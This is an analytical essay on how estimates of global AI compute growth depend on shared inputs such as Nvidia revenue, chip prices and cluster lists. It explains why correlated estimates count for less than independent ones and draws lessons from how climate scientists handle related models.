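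In its stock estimate, Epoch AI found that the known clusters account for about 20% of the money spent on Nvidia's chips. Pilz and colleagues' chip counts imply that the list includes 12–21% of Nvidia's chips by number. The two results agree, but both start from the chips on the same list, so their agreement supports the totals used for comparison. The spending total comes from Nvidia's accounts, and the chip total comes mostly from press reports. These totals may not be fully independent, because analysts sometimes estimate chip numbers from revenue. Pilz and colleagues did this for the A800 and H800, dividing $5 billion of reported spending by $25,000 per chip.

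### From training runs to clusters and back

Pilz and colleagues also compared leading clusters with the largest training runs and concluded that the two had grown together. But they had used the training-run database to find some of the clusters. They also used it to help decide which chips counted as AI chips. For a chip that wasn't in the hardware database, one criterion was whether a developer had used it to train a model in the training-run database.

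They recognised that this could make the comparison circular. Of the 25 largest training runs, they matched 12 to a cluster on their list. Three of these clusters, used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2 and Reka Core, were on the list only because of reports about those training runs. Without them, the list covers 9 of the 25 runs, or 36% instead of 48%. Three of those nine runs produced Llama models, which Meta presumably trained on the same one or two clusters.

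The arithmetic can be circular too. When researchers have estimated a run's training compute from its hardware, the speed that Pilz and colleagues calculate for it comes from the same hardware:

needed speed = (chips × rated speed × time × utilisation) ÷ (time × 0.4) = chips × rated speed × (utilisation ÷ 0.4)

If the original estimate also assumed 40% utilisation, this calculation only gives back the chip speed in the original report. That may be true of GPT-4, because its training compute comes from second-hand reports about the hardware, and the list includes a "Microsoft GPT-4 cluster". The comparison is a better test for a model such as Llama 3.1, because its training compute can be estimated from its published size and amount of training data.

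This problem probably has little effect on the 2.5× trend. A cluster known only from a training run would be about as fast as the run needed. The leading company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest runs needed, so most of them must be known from other sources.

### What else depends on the chip-sales total

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It divides its chip-sales total among companies and puts any chips it can't assign to a major owner in a category called "Other". The parts therefore always add up to the total, so the ownership estimates can't be used to check the total. If the sales database had 10% too many Nvidia chips, the estimates for most owners would also be about 10% too high, but their shares would look the same.

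The analyst estimates behind the division are also less independent than they seem. Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google made up a combined 41.4% of Nvidia's revenue, while Omdia estimated numbers of chips. To compare the two, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's figures so that five companies, including Oracle, had a combined share of 45%, which it chose to be consistent with Bloomberg. Microsoft's share was then 18%, close to Bloomberg's 19%. This agreement supports the estimate of how much Microsoft bought relative to the others, but not the estimate of how much they bought in total.

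The sales database and the data-centre survey have also depended on each other. Epoch AI based its first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips on two surveyed sites and their assumed share of the total. Anyone who then used this total to calculate the survey's coverage would have got the assumption back:

coverage = chips at the sites ÷ (chips at the sites ÷ assumed share) = assumed share

Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million chips ended this circularity for Amazon. The owners dataset still takes its xAI figure directly from the data-centre survey, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is correct.

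The sales total also affects Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In later figures, their combined use is 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of a working stock of 16 million. If the working stock were 10% smaller, their share would be 20%.

### What the estimates don't share

Revenue and site surveys provide separate evidence about the amount of AI compute. Revenue-based estimates depend on Nvidia's chip prices, while site surveys estimate a data centre's size from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, so an error in one of these inputs doesn't affect the other estimate. Both methods use the chips' rated speeds, but they can still disagree about how many chips there are.

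The estimates don't all rely on the same price assumptions. For its estimate of Nvidia's installed compute, Epoch AI assumed that prices fell much faster than it did for the sales database. Pilz and colleagues need prices only to estimate what clusters cost, not to measure their speed.

OpenAI's figures for its own power capacity are the most independent recent evidence of growth, because they don't depend on Nvidia's accounts, the cluster list or chip prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. The figures are very round, though, and if OpenAI or Epoch AI rounded them to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, growth in 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2× to 4.3×.

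Epoch AI converts this power into 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2023 and 1.74 million for 2025, which is growth of about 4.1× a year. The conversion implies that compute per gigawatt grew 1.33× a year. That figure depends on estimates of which chips OpenAI was using, so only the growth in power is independent. The data also cover only OpenAI, whose share of the world's compute was rising.

Estimates that do have separate inputs can confirm each other only if they measure the same thing. Several of the published growth factors match by coincidence:

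| Growth factor | One quantity | Another quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Nvidia's installed compute, 2019–2024 | Electrical power of the largest data centre, 2024–2026 |
| 2.5× | Leading-cluster compute, 2019–early 2025 | Compute additions since 2024 |
| 3.3× | Compute additions, 2022–2025 | Computing power of the largest data centre, 2024–2026 |

The two estimates of 3.3× no longer match when they cover more similar periods. The figure for the largest data centre starts in August 2024, after the surge in chip sales that raised the longer trend in additions to 3.3×. From the start of 2024 to September 2025, additions grew only 2.7× a year. The match at 2.5× is between growth in the size of the biggest clusters over six years and growth in total chip sales over less than three years, and these periods overlap by little more than a year.

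### Where repeated figures come from

A growth factor can look better supported than it is when many publications repeat it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, states that total capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A United Nations University page gives the same two numbers, along with Nvidia's share of over 60%. The United Nations University repeats Stanford's figures, and Stanford credits Epoch AI, so the three sources provide only one independent estimate.

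Stanford also describes the growth factor as growth in total capacity, when it measures growth in quarterly sales. The mistake is easy to make because Emberson describes the trend both ways in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

The running total in Stanford's own chart rises from 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 17.07 million three years later, or 3.9× a year. At 3.3× a year, it would have reached only 10 million. The chart leaves out chips sold before 2022, and counting them lowers the growth rate to 2.9× a year.

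The 17.1 million is also out of date, since it comes from before the data for late 2025 was complete.

Stanford HAI adds that capacity "tracks closely" with investment in AI. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because most of the chip estimates start from chipmakers' revenue, which is what their customers invested in chips. Epoch AI calculated the report's figures for AI data-centre power from the same chip sales, so that chart isn't separate evidence either. All four charts in the report's section on compute use Epoch AI's data.

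Other authors change the meaning of figures they borrow. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many AI systems might have traits, such as agency and personality, that would make them candidates for moral consideration. Shiller cites Epoch AI for the claim that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. But Epoch AI's ten-month doubling time, equivalent to growth of 2.3× a year, describes the number of chips installed, not the supply of new ones.

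The mix-up has little effect on the forecast because Shiller doesn't use this growth rate in the scenarios. Shiller starts with an announcement that Nvidia had sold 3.5 million Blackwell chips, and assumes that these were 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia had 80% of the world's. The chips would then be 60% of world production, which would total 5.8 million. Shiller rounds this down to about 5 million and estimates yearly production at about 10²² FLOP/s. The starting level is therefore a new but rough calculation.

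Shiller also uses different chip speeds from Epoch AI. The report lists the H100 at 4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, about twice Epoch AI's figure. Nvidia advertises this higher speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Totals in FLOP/s from the two sources are therefore hard to compare.

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's total computing power grows 2.2× a year from 2025 to 2030. This is close to the 2.3× for Nvidia's past growth and to the 2.25× that AI 2027 forecast for the world's stock, but it doesn't support either figure. Shiller assumes that computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and that production capacity rises tenfold by 2032. Together these imply that the computing power added each year grows only 1.8× a year. The total grows faster because Shiller starts it at a single year's production, leaving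 out older chips.

AI 2027's 2.25× is also a forecast, not a new measurement of past growth.

### The case for shared inputs

Sharing data also makes the estimates easier to compare. If every researcher used different chip speeds and a different definition of a cluster, it would be hard to tell whether two growth factors differed because of real differences in growth or because of those choices. Because Epoch AI expresses chip sales, ownership and use in the same unit, it can estimate what share of the world's compute one company owns or uses.

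An error that enters in one place is also easier to correct. When Epoch AI adopted Amazon's own figure for Trainium2, the correction carried over from the world total to Amazon's holdings in the owners dataset and to the coverage of the data-centre survey. If three groups had made separate estimates from the same two sites, each would have had to find and correct the error. But until someone finds an error, it spreads as easily as a correction would, and corrections don't reach copies other organisations have already published.

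Open code makes errors easier to find. Epoch AI publishes its calculations for Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPUs, and for the older estimate of Nvidia's installed compute. Anyone who thinks the H100 price is too high can enter a lower one and see how the total and the growth factor change. Some inputs, such as the TPU product mix and the list's Chinese clusters, are harder to check because their sources aren't public.

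## How much several dependent estimates are worth

Averaging several estimates usually improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. An error from a shared input doesn't cancel, so two estimates with a common source are worth less than two with separate sources. A short formula gives the size of the loss when the estimates measure the same quantity.

### The effective number of estimates

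Suppose n estimates of a quantity are equally good. Each one's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one error gives no hint of the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

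variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as accurate:

effective number of estimates = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked this out for someone who consults several experts, as Broomell and Budescu (2009) explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

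Four estimates with a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 are worth 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3 independent ones. Adding more estimates barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.4 here. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

| Correlation | 2 estimates | 4 estimates | 10 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
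| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose each estimate's error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part. The limit exists because averaging n estimates divides the variance of the separate parts by n but leaves the shared part unchanged. The correlation ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance, so a shared error of typically 10% and separate errors of typically 6.5% give a ρ of 0.7.

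Nobody has measured ρ for estimates of AI compute, because there are too few estimates and the true values are unknown. In other fields, Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. But accurate forecasts also rise and fall together, so a correlation between forecasts is only a loose guide to the correlation between their errors.

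A rough estimate from a separate source can be worth more than a better one from the same source. Suppose a reader has one estimate and adds a second whose typical error is 1.43 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the best weighting gives the second estimate no weight. If the errors are independent, the best weighting makes the typical error 18% smaller than that of the first estimate alone.

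### Which errors change a growth factor

A constant percentage error distorts the level of AI compute but not its growth factor. What matters is how the error changes:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × (error ratio at the end ÷ error ratio at the start)^(1/years)

Suppose compute additions grow 2.5× a year, and a researcher estimates them by dividing revenue by an assumed chip price. If the assumed price is 10% too high at the start and 10% too low three years later, the first estimate is 1 ÷ 1.1 of the true value and the last is 1 ÷ 0.9 of it. The error ratio (the estimated value divided by the true one) therefore rises by a factor of 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.22 over the three years, or about 1.07 a year, so the measured growth factor is about 2.67×. If the price errors came in the opposite order, it would be about 2.34×.

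The same drift distorts an estimate of annual growth more over a short period. Over one year it would turn 2.5× into 3.06×, but over six years into only 2.59×.

Prices aren't the only input that can drift. This table shows how true growth of 2.5× would appear after some plausible changes in other inputs:

| Input | What goes wrong | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Product mix | After one year, 60% of spending goes to a new chip with twice the computing power per dollar, but the researcher assumes 50% | 2.34× |
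| Coverage | A list's share of all compute rises from 10% to 15% in three years, and the researcher assumes it is constant | 2.86× |
| Networking share | Networking falls from 25% to 10% of revenue in two and a quarter years, and the researcher assumes 20% throughout | 2.31× |
| Number format | Over six years, the clusters on a list switch from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings, which doubles their rated speed | 2.81× |

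The networking figures are close to what happened to Nvidia between 2022 and late 2024. The change in number format is an error only if the reader wants to measure growth at a fixed format.

The effect of an error in the product mix on estimated growth can also reverse. Once the new chip has completely replaced the old one, the researcher can no longer get the split between them wrong. In the example, growth would look too slow in the first year and too fast in the second, at 2.67×. A fit over several years would mostly avoid the problem, but a comparison of two neighbouring years wouldn't.

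Governments face a similar problem when they estimate trends in greenhouse gas emissions. In its 2006 guidelines for national emissions inventories, the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, separates errors that affect the first and last years equally from errors that affect only one year. If each year's total has a typical error of 10% and the errors are independent, the ratio between two years has a typical error of about 14%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio's typical error falls to 4.5%.

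Correlation between the years of one series therefore makes the growth factor more accurate, while correlation between separate estimates of the same growth factor makes their average less accurate.

### What agreement can reveal

Suppose two estimates both contain the same error s, and each also has an error of its own:

first estimate = true value + s + e₁

second estimate = true value + s + e₂

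Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the shared error s and leaves e₁ − e₂, so the gap between the estimates doesn't depend on the size of s. If the price error in the earlier example affected two methods equally, both could give about 2.67× when the truth was 2.5×.

Dependent estimates also tend to agree more closely than independent ones, even though their average is less accurate. With typical errors of 10%:

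| | Independent | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between two estimates | 14% | 8% |
| Typical error of their average | 7% | 9% |

Someone who judged accuracy by agreement would prefer the wrong pair.

Agreement between two estimates tests the inputs they don't share. Epoch AI's two methods for Nvidia use different prices and different sources for the product mix, but they agree on the compute added in 2024. This is some evidence for both sets of assumptions, although errors in the mix and the prices could still offset each other.

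### Combining 90% intervals

Combining separately published intervals as if their errors were independent gives too narrow a result. Suppose four estimates all give growth of 2.5× a year, each with a 90% interval of 2.20× to 2.84×. If their errors were independent, the average would have a 90% interval of 2.35× to 2.66×. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, the correct interval is 2.23× to 2.80×, only slightly narrower than for one estimate. The interval that assumes independence would then contain the true value only about 65% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale.

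Published intervals may also leave out shared errors entirely. For example, the bootstrap interval for Nvidia's installed compute excludes errors in revenue and prices. If all four intervals covered only the errors specific to each estimate, combining them as if they were independent would give a nominal 90% interval that contained the true value 39% of the time.

A better method is to simulate all the estimates together. In each run, the computer draws one value for each shared input and uses it everywhere that input appears. The IPCC guidelines describe a US study of carbon in farm soils that did this across years. The researchers used the same random values for the effects of farming practices in the first and last years, because they assumed that a practice has the same effect on soil no matter when farmers adopt it. A simulation of AI compute could draw one H100 price in each run and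 use it in every estimate that depends on it.

When a full simulation isn't possible, the guidelines suggest calculating two extreme cases, one with independent errors and one with complete correlation. For the four estimates above, the ranges are 2.35–2.66× and 2.20–2.84×, respectively. Comparing them shows how much the correlation affects the result, even for a reader who can't estimate it.

### How climate scientists treat related models

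Climate scientists have studied dependent estimates for longer, and have many more of them. They usually base projections on models from different research centres, and many studies take a simple average of the results. But the centres share ideas and sometimes computer code. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti and colleagues found that most models in a new generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared code with other models. They argued that this dependence "largely goes unnoticed".

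*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways to measure dependence between climate models. One is to trace the models' history. A 2018 study it describes counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that models had in common, and found that sharing even one identical component made their results measurably more alike. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) traces the code of 167 models and sorts them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often have similar climate properties.

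Researchers can also compare the models' outputs, such as patterns of temperature and rainfall. Models that share components tend to produce similar results, but two models can also agree for different reasons, or because both are right. Comparing the models' errors, measured against observations, partly solves this problem. In *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, Brands found strongly correlated errors among models with similar atmospheric components.

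Even correlated errors don't always mean that models are related. The weather in any given year is partly random, so a perfect model wouldn't match the observations exactly. Abramowitz and colleagues note that the errors of two perfect, unrelated models should have a correlation of about 0.5, because both models are compared with the same observed weather. Similarly, if a company rounds up the figure it discloses, two chip counts compared with that figure will both look too low, even if they share no inputs.

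Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many separate models a collection effectively contains. Using two methods on 24 models, they found that the number was much smaller than 24. Having several models from the same centre explained only part of the difference, because all the models had some errors in common. Similarly, estimates of AI compute from a second research group would help, but they wouldn't be fully independent if both groups used the same company accounts.

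#### Choosing weights

Counting related models separately can shift an average as well as make it look too certain. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) gives a 72% probability that warming will exceed 2°C in a scenario with moderate emissions when 13 selected models are used, and 85% when all 24 available models are used, including several variants of the same models.

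The same can happen with growth factors. Suppose two estimates of the same growth factor are 2.5× and 3.3×, and two other publications repeat the 3.3×. Averaging all four figures on a logarithmic scale gives 3.1×, while averaging only the two original estimates gives 2.9×.

Abramowitz and colleagues generally recommend using one climate model per research institution, but they would remove near-copies from different institutions and keep clearly different models from the same institution. Kuma and colleagues instead propose weighting models by family or shared code. Their weights partly reconcile the different estimates of climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) from the two latest generations of models.

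Other schemes give more weight to models that match past observations and less to models that resemble others. The results can vary greatly with the variable, region, period or set of observations. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which choosing models by past performance, without considering dependence, could give a worse average than choosing at random. They advise against using weights that haven't passed a test on data not used to set them.

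Such tests are hard to design because nobody can observe the future climate. One approach treats one model's future as the truth and checks how well the weighted average of the others predicts it, but if all the models share a bias, the test will be too easy. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out that a new generation of models isn't a fully independent test either when the modelling centres have kept much of the old code. Likewise, updating a growth trend with new quarters from the same chip-sales database can test whether growth has continued, but not whether the method is sound.

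Climate scientists still disagree about how to define dependence. Climate models should all use the established equations of fluid motion, so sharing those isn't a fault. Models will also become more alike if they all approach the truth, so a scheme that penalises similarity could give good models too little weight. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that equal weighting is still the most common approach, despite growing evidence that it isn't the best.

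Elaborate weights would be even harder to justify for AI compute, because researchers have only a few estimates and a few company disclosures, while climate scientists have dozens of models and decades of observations. Tracing the history of each estimate is more practical, because most of the methods are public and much shorter than the code of a climate model.

### A procedure for comparing growth factors

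A reader who finds several growth factors can compare them in five steps:

1. **Match the quantity, period and unit.** Set aside the figures that don't match, or recalculate them if the data are available.
2. **Find the original estimates.** Count a figure and all its repeats as one estimate.
3. **Trace the inputs.** For each one, ask how much an error would change the growth factor and whether the error could have drifted. A shared price that is always 10% too high matters less than a shared product mix that is wrong only in the latest year.
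4. **Group the estimates by common source.** If the main uncertainty comes from a shared input, treat the group as little more than one estimate, and use the member with the best evidence. If the estimates share only minor inputs, the effective-number formula with a few values of ρ shows how much the group could be worth.
5. **Compare the groups.** Agreement between them supports only the inputs that differ. If they disagree, look first at those inputs, then recheck whether the estimates really measure the same thing.

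Suppose a reader wants to know how fast compute additions have grown since 2024 and finds four figures. Stanford and the United Nations University both give 3.3× a year, but both repeat Epoch AI's January trend, which starts in 2022 and so covers the wrong period. Epoch AI gives 2.5× for the trend since 2024 and 2.7× for 2025 compared with 2024, but these two figures use many of the same quarters from the same sales database. The four figures therefore amount to one estimate, and a second independent estimate would have to come from outside that database.
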